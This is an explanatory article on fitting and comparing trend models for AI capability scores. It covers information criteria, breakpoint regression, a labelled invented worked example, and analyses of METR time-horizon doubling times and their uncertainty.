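# How to fit and compare trend models for AI capabilities when the rate of progress changes

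## Trend lines, breaks and the tools for comparing them

A capability trend is a line or curve fitted to AI models' capability scores, plotted by release date. Forecasters use its slope at the latest date to estimate the current rate of progress, and extend it to estimate when models will reach a given level of ability. Both estimates depend on which line or curve the forecaster chose. If progress sped up partway through the record, a single straight line averages the old and new rates, and can still pass close to every point. A more flexible curve will follow the speed-up, but it will also follow a few lucky scores in a row. Statisticians call choosing between these lines and curves model selection, and most of the standard tools for it can be run in a spreadsheet.

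(The word "model" has two meanings in this field. AI models are the points on the plot; trend models are the lines and curves through them.)

### The scores and the logarithmic scale

This work often uses two scores. One is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give an estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4.

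The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each AI model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Its units have no meaning outside the index. On the scale in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and every other AI model's score is relative to those two.

Neither score uses release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates enter only when the results are plotted, so the exponential growth in time horizons is an empirical finding that the method does not force. The same holds for the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper whose approach the index applies, reports that estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time, although the method has no information about time or computing power. A bend in either plot is therefore also a finding about AI progress or about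 the tasks and benchmarks behind the score.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, which makes them awkward to read on an ordinary axis. Take a horizon of 5 minutes that doubles at regular intervals to 10, 20, 40 and 80. On an ordinary axis the early points lie flat along the bottom and the last one shoots up, and the eye cannot tell steady doubling from doubling that is itself speeding up. Logarithms fix this. If the horizon starts at H₀ and has a doubling time of D, then

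H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

and taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

which is a straight line in t with slope 1/D. Equal steps up the axis are now equal numbers of doublings. A straight line on this scale has one doubling time throughout, and an upward bend means growth faster than any fixed doubling time (superexponential growth). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which is a slope of 1.7 doublings a year, or a factor of 3.3. They added that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. Whether it did is exactly the kind of question a single fitted line cannot answer.

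Analysts don't need to take the logarithm of the ECI before fitting a trend, because the index already behaves like a logarithmic scale. Gaining a given number of points multiplies an AI model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Analysts therefore quote the ECI's trend in points per year.

Before fitting a trend, analysts also have to choose which AI models to include. They usually use the frontier series, which consists of the AI models that beat every earlier one on a given measure. Including every release would mix progress at the frontier with small, cheap AI models that weren't designed to set records.

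### The candidate trend models

Let y be the score (the untransformed ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon) and t the time since the first point. The other letters are constants to estimate from the data. Column k counts those constants plus one for the size of the scatter, for a reason explained with the information criteria below.

| Trend model | Formula | k | Rate of progress at time t |
|---|---|---|---|
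| Single line | y = a + bt | 3 | b |
| Broken line | y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) | 5 | b before τ, b + c after |
| Line with a level shift | y = a + bt, plus d from time τ on | 5 | b, apart from the jump |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 4 | b + 2ct |
| S-curve (logistic) | y = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 4 | ry(1 − y/L) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 4 | b/(t₀ − t)² |

The broken line adds a term to the single line. This term is zero up to the breakpoint τ and changes the slope from b to b + c afterwards, with the two segments meeting at τ. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is how many times faster progress is after the break than before.

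In a level shift, the score jumps once by d and then continues rising at the old rate, as might happen if a new training method lifted every later AI model by the same amount. Forecasters need to distinguish this from a change in slope, because only a change in slope affects future growth. A single line fitted across a jump will be too steep. If the points are evenly spaced and the jump comes halfway through a record of length T, the slope is too high by about 1.5d/T, and a forecaster who extends the line treats a one-time gain as continuing growth.

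When both changes happen together, the formula needs both c and d, which gives two separate straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a version that groups AI models by type, with one line for reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before answering) and another for the rest.

The quadratic has no break date. Its slope changes by the same amount every year, so it suits an explanation based on gradual acceleration better than one based on a sudden change in method. Epoch AI requires c to be zero or positive, which rules out a curve that would later turn downward.

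S-curves and hyperbolas imply much stronger claims about the future. An S-curve climbs, is steepest at time m and levels off at a ceiling L. Its early part looks like an exponential, so data from before the slowdown hold almost no information about the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not using an S-curve, because small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. A hyperbola with positive b goes to infinity at the finite date t₀, which is why Epoch AI calls it a "singularity" model. METR fitted a hyperbola to time horizons for AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fit much better, but that comparison covers little of the period in which a speed-up might show.

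### Least squares and R²

Fitting a trend model means choosing its constants so that the curve runs close to the points. For each point i, the residual is the observed score minus the score on the curve. Least squares chooses the constants that make the residual sum of squares as small as possible:

RSS = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value. Squaring stops positive and negative misses from cancelling, and it makes one miss of 10 count as much as a hundred misses of 1. For the single line and the quadratic, a formula gives the answer directly. A broken line takes one more step. With the breakpoint held at some date the remaining constants again come from a formula, so the analyst tries each plausible date in turn and keeps the one with the lowest RSS. S-curves and hyperbolas need a numerical search from a starting guess, which sometimes stops in the wrong place.

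The usual summary of fit is R². It compares the RSS with the total sum of squares (TSS), which is what the RSS would be for a flat line at the average score:

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

An R² of 0.97 means that the trend leaves 3% of the variation around the average unexplained. R² compares the trend with a flat line at the average, which fits a steadily climbing series poorly. Almost any upward trend fitted to such a series will do much better, so a high R² mostly confirms that the scores went up.

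R² also can't be used to choose between a simple trend model and an extended one. A single line is a broken line with c = 0, so the best-fitting broken line can never have a higher RSS than the best single line. In practice its RSS is always lower, because a nonzero c fits some of the noise in real data. The same argument applies to any added parameter, until a curve with as many parameters as there are data points passes through all of them and the RSS is zero. *Selecting predictors*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, states that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising R² and that both always select the model with the most variables.

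R² is a poor guide for choosing between S-shaped curves, as a simulation in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* (Spiess and Neumeyer, 2010) shows. Spiess and Neumeyer sampled a known S-curve with three constants at 26 points, added random noise 2,000 times at each of six noise levels, and fitted nine kinds of S-shaped curve to every data set. At a medium noise level, adjusted R², which includes a small deduction for extra constants, picked the right curve in 48% of the runs and was strongly biased towards curves with too many constants. Two of the information criteria described below, AICc and BIC, picked the right curve in 83% and 84% of the runs. The R² values were very close even when the fits were not equally good. At low noise, the right curve scored 0.99998 and a clearly wrong one 0.99958. At the highest noise level, every measure, including AICc and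 BIC, picked the right curve in fewer than half of the runs.

### AIC, AICc and BIC

Information criteria put a price on each parameter. For n points and k parameters, with a least-squares fit, the three common ones are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better. The first term falls as the fit gets tighter and the rest rises with k, so an extra parameter has to reduce the RSS by enough to cover its own cost. With ten points, one more parameter improves the AIC only if it cuts the RSS by more than 18%. With a hundred points a cut of 2% is enough. The corresponding figures for BIC are 21% and 4.5%.

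Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, say that k must include every estimated quantity, so a straight line has k = 3: the slope, the intercept and the variance of the errors. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, show that the date of a break adds the usual 2 to the AIC if the segments meet, but should add 6 if the trend jumps. Searching through many possible dates also makes it more likely that noise will look like a break, which calls for a stricter test than these counts provide.

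AIC and BIC were designed for different purposes, though they look similar. Hirotugu Akaike derived AIC to estimate how much information a fitted model loses relative to reality, which in practice means how well it would predict new data from the same process. AICc has the same purpose but corrects a bias that makes AIC favour overly complex models in small samples. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless n is more than about 40 times the k of the largest candidate, which for a broken line means over 200 points. The time-horizon data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed have 26 AI models, so by this rule AICc is the version to use for almost any AI capability trend.

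BIC comes from a Bayesian calculation by Gideon Schwarz. As the amount of data grows without limit, it selects the simplest of the candidate models closest to the truth. With little data, it tends to select a model that is too simple. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, Arlot and Celisse (2009) describe the two aims as estimation and identification, and cite a proof that no procedure can be fully optimal at both in regression.

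Trend analysts ask both kinds of question. "What will the score be a year from now?" is estimation, while "Did the rate of progress change in 2024?" is closer to identification. AIC is a risky choice for the second question. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that it often finds substantially too many changes, although the paper treats jumps in an average, a simpler setting than changes in slope. *Selecting predictors* recommends AIC and AICc for forecasting, on the grounds that a true underlying model rarely if ever exists and that finding it would not guarantee the best forecasts. This seems right for forecasts. But when an analyst wants to announce that progress has accelerated, the main worry is a false alarm, so BIC's tendency to select fewer changes is useful.

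The least-squares formulas assume independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. AI capability data fit these assumptions poorly. A company may release several closely related AI models within months, and if one of them lies above the trend, its siblings probably do too. All the AI models in a time-horizon plot attempt the same tasks, so a quirk in the task suite shifts neighbouring points in the same direction. In a frontier series, each point must exceed all earlier ones. Dependence of this kind usually means that 26 points carry less information than 26 independent ones would, and a formula that uses n = 26 will then favour extra parameters too readily. Equal variance is also doubtful, because METR labels its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

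Only differences between scores are meaningful, and only when every candidate was fitted to the same points on the same scale. A common mistake is to use the RSS from each fit to compare a curve for the raw time horizon with a line for its logarithm. Burnham and Anderson's rough guidelines for AIC and AICc are that a candidate within 2 of the best score has substantial support, one 4 to 7 behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. The relative likelihood of two candidates is e^(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between their scores, so a gap of 10 corresponds to about 150 to one.

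The gap, however large, only measures how the candidates on the list compare with each other. If an analyst compares two bad trend models, one will still score better, possibly by a lot. Burnham and Anderson similarly point out that a BIC-based probability near 1 does not justify inferring that the favoured model is true.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation tests predictions directly. As Arlot and Celisse describe it, the analyst splits the data, fits each candidate model to one part (the training sample), measures its errors on the other (the validation sample), and selects the candidate with the smallest estimated error, often after repeating this over many splits. Because the scored points were not used in fitting, an extra parameter that only followed noise should not improve the score. A common version, leave-one-out, removes each point in turn and predicts it from all the rest.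 The general method assumes that the data are independent and come from one distribution, which is not true of a time series. Leave-one-out is also a poor test of forecasts because most of the points it removes have neighbours on both sides, so it largely measures how well a curve fills gaps rather than how well it extends beyond the data. Training on early points and scoring on later ones addresses this problem. Expanding-window cross-validation does this repeatedly, moving the cut-off date forward each time.

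### A worked example with ten invented scores

This invented example uses ten half-yearly frontier scores, which could be points on a capability index. From t = 0 to 9, the scores are 101, 103, 109, 111, 116, 125, 131, 139, 149 and 156.

The best single line has a slope of 6.28 points per half-year, an RSS of 99.6 and an R² of 0.97. Despite the high R², the residuals suggest that the trend bends upward. The first three points lie above the line, the next five lie below it, and the last two lie above it again. A straight line fitted to an upward bend produces this pattern, which would rarely arise from independent errors.

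For a broken line, the RSS is 14.6 with the breakpoint at t = 3, 7.7 at t = 4 and 20.0 at t = 5, so t = 4 is the best whole-number date. The slope is 3.85 before the break and 8.07 after it, a ratio of 2.1. A finer search moves the breakpoint to about 3.8 and lowers the RSS to 7.2, which changes little. The table also includes a quadratic.

| | Single line | Broken line, t = 4 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
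| Parameters (k) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| RSS | 99.6 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| R² | 0.970 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| AIC | 29.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| AICc | 33.0 | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| BIC | 29.9 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Slope at t = 9 | 6.28 | 8.07 | 9.96 |
| Prediction for t = 13 | 177 | 188 | 204 |

In the first two columns, the broken line beats the single line by 21.6 on AIC, 21.0 on BIC and 10.6 on AICc. The small-sample correction in AICc roughly halves the margin and lowers the relative likelihood from about 49,000:1 to 200:1. This correction, the last term in the AICc formula, is 4 for the single line and 15 for the broken line. With ten points, the two extra parameters must reduce the RSS by 78% before AICc improves. Here they reduce it by 92%. With n this small, forgetting to count the error variance in k would raise the AICc margin to 15.3.

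The single line's slope of 6.28 is too steep for the first half of the data and 22% below the broken line's current rate, so its error grows as the forecast extends. By t = 13, two years after the last score, the two forecasts are 11 points apart. The single line reaches a score of 200 at t = 16.6, while the broken line reaches it at t = 14.4, about thirteen months earlier. The forecasts differ this much even though the single line has an R² of 0.97.

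The quadratic scores less than 2 worse than the broken line on AIC and BIC, which is practically a tie, but 5.2 better on AICc because it has one fewer parameter. Following the advice to use AICc in small samples therefore means choosing a smooth acceleration with no break. That choice also changes the forecast by 16 points, more than the difference between the broken-line and single-line forecasts. The ten scores are good evidence that the rate went up, but poor evidence about whether it went up at a particular date or is still going up. The two-year forecast depends mostly on which of these is true.

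Holding back the last three scores gives a separate check. When fitted only to t = 0 to 6, the single line underpredicts the scores at t = 7, 8 and 9 by 5, 10 and 12 points. The broken line, with its breakpoint chosen again using only the first seven points (again t = 4), has a typical error of 1.2 points on the held-out scores, and the quadratic has 2.1. The single line clearly fails this check, but one split with three test points is too little evidence to prefer the broken line to the quadratic.

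At t = 6, before those last three scores existed, AIC and BIC would both have favoured the broken line over the single line by about 7. AICc would have favoured the single line by 45, because with seven points and five parameters the broken line's correction term is 60. This correction protects against false breaks, but it can also make AICc miss a real change for some time after it happens, which is when a forecaster would most like to know about it.

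## METR's time-horizon line and its change of slope

METR's time-horizon chart shows what is probably the best-known capability trend, and analysts have argued since 2025 about whether its slope has changed. To draw the chart, METR first turns each AI model's results into one number, the horizon, and then fits a straight line through the horizons.

### From task results to a doubling time

METR's original suite had 170 software tasks, ranging from a multiple-choice question that takes a few seconds to projects of about 30 hours. Skilled professionals worked through most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, passing or failing. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

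P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task length, and h and β are constants to estimate. At t = h the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to β = 0.86. With that β, an AI model with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

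In the second stage, METR regresses the logarithm of the horizon on release date using ordinary least squares. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. METR computed the interval with a bootstrap, resampling task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting everything each time. The current version includes models up to OpenAI's o3 and gives a doubling time of 207 days.

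The long-run slope is much more certain than any single horizon. The horizon doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), so an error of one doubling at either end changes the slope only slightly. Errors from the shared task suite also have little effect on the slope, because they tend to move all the horizons together.

### A faster slope from a few points

METR found the faster 2024 slope before it fitted the seven-month line. In early exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine AI models from 2023 and 2024 on the longer tasks only. The time horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, and about every three months when they used only the 2024 models. Only two of the nine models dated from 2023, and the team concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. So they wrote 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, on which GPT-2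 and GPT-3 could score above zero, and extended the record back to 2019.

That made the long-run slope stable, but the slope since 2024 remained uncertain. On the full suite, the doubling time for 2024 models was 104 days in the first version of the paper and 143 days in the current one. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 commentary, METR's early suggestion of a doubling every three to five months rested on six data points. o3 made the evidence for a faster trend a little stronger because it lies above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but one high point could reflect a jump in level as easily as a new slope.

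In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models and kept the old estimates for models released before 2023.

| AI models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
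| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure in the top row didn't change, though the fit became slightly less linear. The figures in the other two rows fell by about a fifth, a change that the long-run line alone doesn't show.

The doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 to 89 across the three windows, as it would if the trend bent upward on a logarithmic scale. A constant growth rate would give roughly the same doubling time in all three. The 2024 window is the shortest and has the fewest points, and METR gave no intervals for it.

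Much of the revision came from the change in tasks. The new suite cut the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. The two models came out 21 months apart, so their horizons imply a doubling every 5.2 months on the old suite (4.0 doublings) and every 3.6 months on the new one (5.9 doublings). METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

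METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That doubling time means tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original line, which doubles every seven months.

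### What the long-run slope costs a forecaster

Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies a horizon by 2^(24/7), or about 11, and a four-month doubling time by 2^(24/4), or 64. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. At the seven-month rate, that horizon would reach 129 hours in February 2028, a little over three work weeks. At the four-month rate, it would reach 768 hours, or more than four and a half months of work.

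The gap looks smaller when measured in dates. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. The fast line reaches that length in May 2027, and the slow line reaches it about a year later, in spring 2028.

One forecaster has already run into this problem. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 2019–2025 trend implied a leading horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because the recent rate might be faster. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. GPT-6 Astra reached a work week by November, which matches the 80th percentile if a work week means 40 hours, though it was measured on a suite with longer tasks.

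### One line or two

A reanalysis on the discussion forum LessWrong formally tested whether the slope had changed. It used only the AI models that set a record on release, and fitted a single line and a two-segment broken line to the base-10 logarithms of their horizons in minutes. The broken line had the lower BIC. It also had smaller errors and a higher R², but the author gave these little weight because a broken line nearly always does better on both.

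To check that the result didn't depend on a few points, the author removed a random 20% of the data, refitted both trend models, and repeated this a few thousand times. The author found it "pretty clear" from the refits that the broken line fits METR's data better. When fitted to the full data, the broken line changes slope in February or March 2024.

A commenter who had worked on piecewise regression doubted the date. In that commenter's experience the hinge, the point where the two segments meet, is not robust, particularly when the two slopes are similar. The commenter asked for the spread of hinge dates across the refits and bet that it would vary by several months. The spread was:

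| Percentile of refits | Breakpoint | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

Half of the refits put the break within a two-and-a-half-month window, which is narrower than the commenter expected. But the distribution is lopsided. The latest 25% of the break dates fall in early and mid-May 2024, around the release of GPT-4o, which suggests that one or two data points determine where the break is placed. The earliest 5% fall more than fifteen months before the median.

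These percentiles also understate the uncertainty, because each refit reuses 80% of the data points. For an average, the spread across such refits is half the sampling error. That ratio may not hold for a hinge, so doubling the window to five months is a rough correction at best. The refits also ignore the uncertainty in each measured horizon.

Another commenter objected to the test itself, because an analyst can always use an extra parameter to make the line pass exactly through the last point, so a better fit shows little. The author replied that this was why the test used BIC. The commenter still found BIC arbitrary, a way to "bake in your priors" about straight and broken lines, but when asked for an alternative suggested little beyond looking at the plot. The commenter thought the rigorous version would be to state subjective odds first, such as 4 to 1 for the single line, and then update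 them by how well each trend model predicts the data overall.

The objection is correct, but it matters only when the result is close. BIC approximates the Bayesian update for someone who starts with even odds and only vague expectations about the slopes. If someone starts with odds of 4 to 1 against a model, a BIC advantage of 2.8 for that model makes the odds even, and an advantage of 7.4 makes them 10 to 1 in its favour. A sceptic can therefore combine the BIC gap with their own starting odds. This does not protect against correlated errors.

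### Three dates for one bend

METR starts its fast window in January 2024. The median break in the LessWrong refits is in late April 2024. Epoch AI fitted a break to METR's time horizons and put it in October 2024, with progress 40% faster afterwards. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split the record by calendar year and found that most of the change came later still. His doubling times were about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

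METR and Greenblatt chose calendar cut-offs and measured the slope on each side, rather than estimating a break date. This shows that the rate differs between periods but not when it changed.

April and October are both estimates, and a little algebra shows how they can come from similar data. The hinge is where the old line and the new line cross. If an error moves one line up or down relative to the other by δ doublings, the crossing moves by

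δ / (b₂ − b₁)

where b₁ and b₂ are the two slopes in doublings per month. For doubling times of seven and four months, the slopes differ by 0.107, so an error of half a doubling moves the hinge by 4.7 months. If the new slope is only 40% steeper, as Epoch AI found, the same error moves it by almost nine months. At that slope ratio, the six months between April and October correspond to a relative error of 27% in the horizons. METR's January 2026 revision lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57%.

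Requiring the segments to meet can also bias the estimated date of the change. Suppose that progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and that horizons also jumped by half a doubling at that moment. A broken line has no term for the jump. The new, higher line, extended backward, crosses the old one 4.7 months earlier, so the fitted break lands in late April, which matches the LessWrong median. METR's series is too sparse to show whether such a jump happened, but if one did, a fitted break in April could have a cause in September.

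### What could have changed the rate

The LessWrong author tested explanations for the change of slope by their timing. This ruled out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, because OpenAI's InstructGPT had used it in 2022, well before any of the proposed breaks.

The arrival of reasoning models explains a change of slope in October well, but one in April badly. The author pointed out that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster segment. The author later fitted separate lines to the two types, including models that hadn't set records, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning explained the change after all. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models follow their own line. This kind of evidence is weaker than it looks because most reasoning models came out after most of the others, so separate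 lines by type will look much like separate lines by date. Only non-reasoning models released after September 2024 can help distinguish the two explanations, and few of those set records.

Several commenters thought a better explanation was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an AI model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. One cited GRPO, a training algorithm suited to this that was published in 2024. Another noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering, months before o1, that people suspected it had been trained this way. This would fit a break in spring or summer 2024. The author replied that they didn't know exactly when the method came into wide use, and that whether it was 2024 or 2025 would make a big difference. Without that date, the explanation would fit almost any of the proposed breaks. Cleaner training data, which a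 commenter traced to a mid-2023 paper, has the same weakness as an explanation.

Part of the bend could also come from using human time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task is for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A small gain in ability can therefore raise an AI model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. Frontier AI models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024.

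But the scale can't explain the pace since then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly across the easy stretch of the scale, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, beyond that stretch. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of its 95% interval, the later doubling time would be 4.8 months. Correcting for difficulty would shrink the gains of 2023 and 2024 relative to the later ones, which would probably make the break later and sharper.

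### Errors that grow at the frontier

The newest horizons matter most for the current slope and are also the least certain. The table shows METR's estimates on the 1.1 suite, with the width of each 95% interval in doublings.

| AI model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.7 |
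| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 2.7 |

The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, the logistic curve must be fitted to both successes on shorter tasks and failures on longer ones. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and people have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When an AI model solves many of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to locate the 50% point well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite nearly saturated, and METR attached the warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

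With so few long tasks, results on short ones start to affect the long horizons. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The real data include a few failures on trivial tasks, which the logistic curve can fit only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks.

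The regularisation error affected the same slope, β. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls constants towards zero to keep a fit from becoming extreme. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak AI models and raise those of strong ones, making the trend too steep. Correcting the error reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The error was much smaller than the intervals, but unlike random noise it pushed the frontier in one direction.

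Ordinary least squares gives every point the same weight, however uncertain it is. If the errors average zero, the slope is still right on average, but it is less precise than it could be and the usual standard error is wrong. The imprecision is worst for the current rate, which is what forecasters care about. With eleven record-setting AI models spaced evenly over three years, an error of one doubling in the last model's horizon changes the slope of a single line by 0.15 doublings a year, or 5% if the true doubling time is four months. If the analyst fits a separate line to the last five models, the same error changes that line's slope by 0.67 doublings a year, or 22%. Fitting a separate line reduces the bias from averaging two rates, but it makes the estimate of the current rate depend heavily on the newest and noisiest scores.

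The standard remedy is weighted least squares, which weights each point in inverse proportion to its error variance, so Opus 4.6 would count about 0.3 times as much as GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to the 2019–2025 slope, but they checked this before any AI model had come near the top of the suite. Selection is another problem, because a frontier series keeps only record scores, and the noisier the scores are, the more often a record is partly due to luck.

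Weighting can't correct errors that are all in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of the expert guesses at task length fall within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are probably too high, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but doesn't substantially change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so this error could make progress appear to accelerate. In a separate note on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR relays a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

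ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through both stages of the method. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring about the long trend, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. There was not enough data to test for one possible bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the line would understate recent growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that Bayesian refits support several different curves about equally well.

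## Four curves that fit the time-horizon data equally well

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, fits four trend shapes to the task results that METR uses to estimate time horizons. All four fit about equally well, but the linear and quadratic curves reach the same distant milestone two and a half years apart.

The analysis is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior for every unknown constant, which is a probability distribution over its plausible values, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Unlike METR's two-stage method, the reanalysis estimates all the unknowns together, so the uncertainty in the trend includes the uncertainty about each AI model's ability.

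### From exam marking to a trend in ability

The method comes from educational testing. A student's percentage of right answers depends partly on which questions were on the exam, so item response theory estimates the students and the questions at the same time. In the two-parameter version, the probability that AI model i solves task j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the AI model's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the AI model succeeds half the time. Discrimination sets how sharply success depends on ability. An AI model one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3. In METR's own curve the steepness varies by AI model, while here it varies by task.

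Ability and difficulty have no natural units, so the post ties difficulty to human time:

bⱼ = α + κ ln tⱼ + uⱼ

Here tⱼ is the time a person needs, α and κ are constants, and uⱼ is a random amount by which the task is harder or easier than average for its length. METR's curve has no uⱼ term. The estimated standard deviation of uⱼ is 1.51. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor is about 23, so a 10-minute task can be as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

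Ability then depends on the release date:

θᵢ = f(xᵢ) + vᵢ

where xᵢ is the date in years, measured from the average date of September 2024, and vᵢ lets an AI model sit above or below the trend. An AI model's 50% horizon h is the length at which average difficulty equals its ability, which gives ln h = (θ − α)/κ. A straight line in ability is therefore a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon. The four versions share all of this and differ only in f.

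| Shape of f | Constants in f | What the time horizon does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Grows exponentially, with one doubling time |
| Quadratic | 3 | Grows superexponentially |
| Power law | 3 | Grows faster or slower than exponentially, depending on an estimated exponent |
| Saturating | 4 | Levels off at a ceiling |

The linear version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The power law's estimated exponent was in the superexponential range, and the author concluded that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth, at least with that curve. But the saturating curve, which has to slow down eventually, fitted just as well.

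### ELPD-LOO and a gap of six points

The post compares the four with a score called ELPD-LOO, short for expected log pointwise predictive density, estimated by leaving one observation out. For each result yᵢ, the analyst asks what probability the fitted model would give it after learning from all the other results, takes the logarithm and adds these up:

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ)

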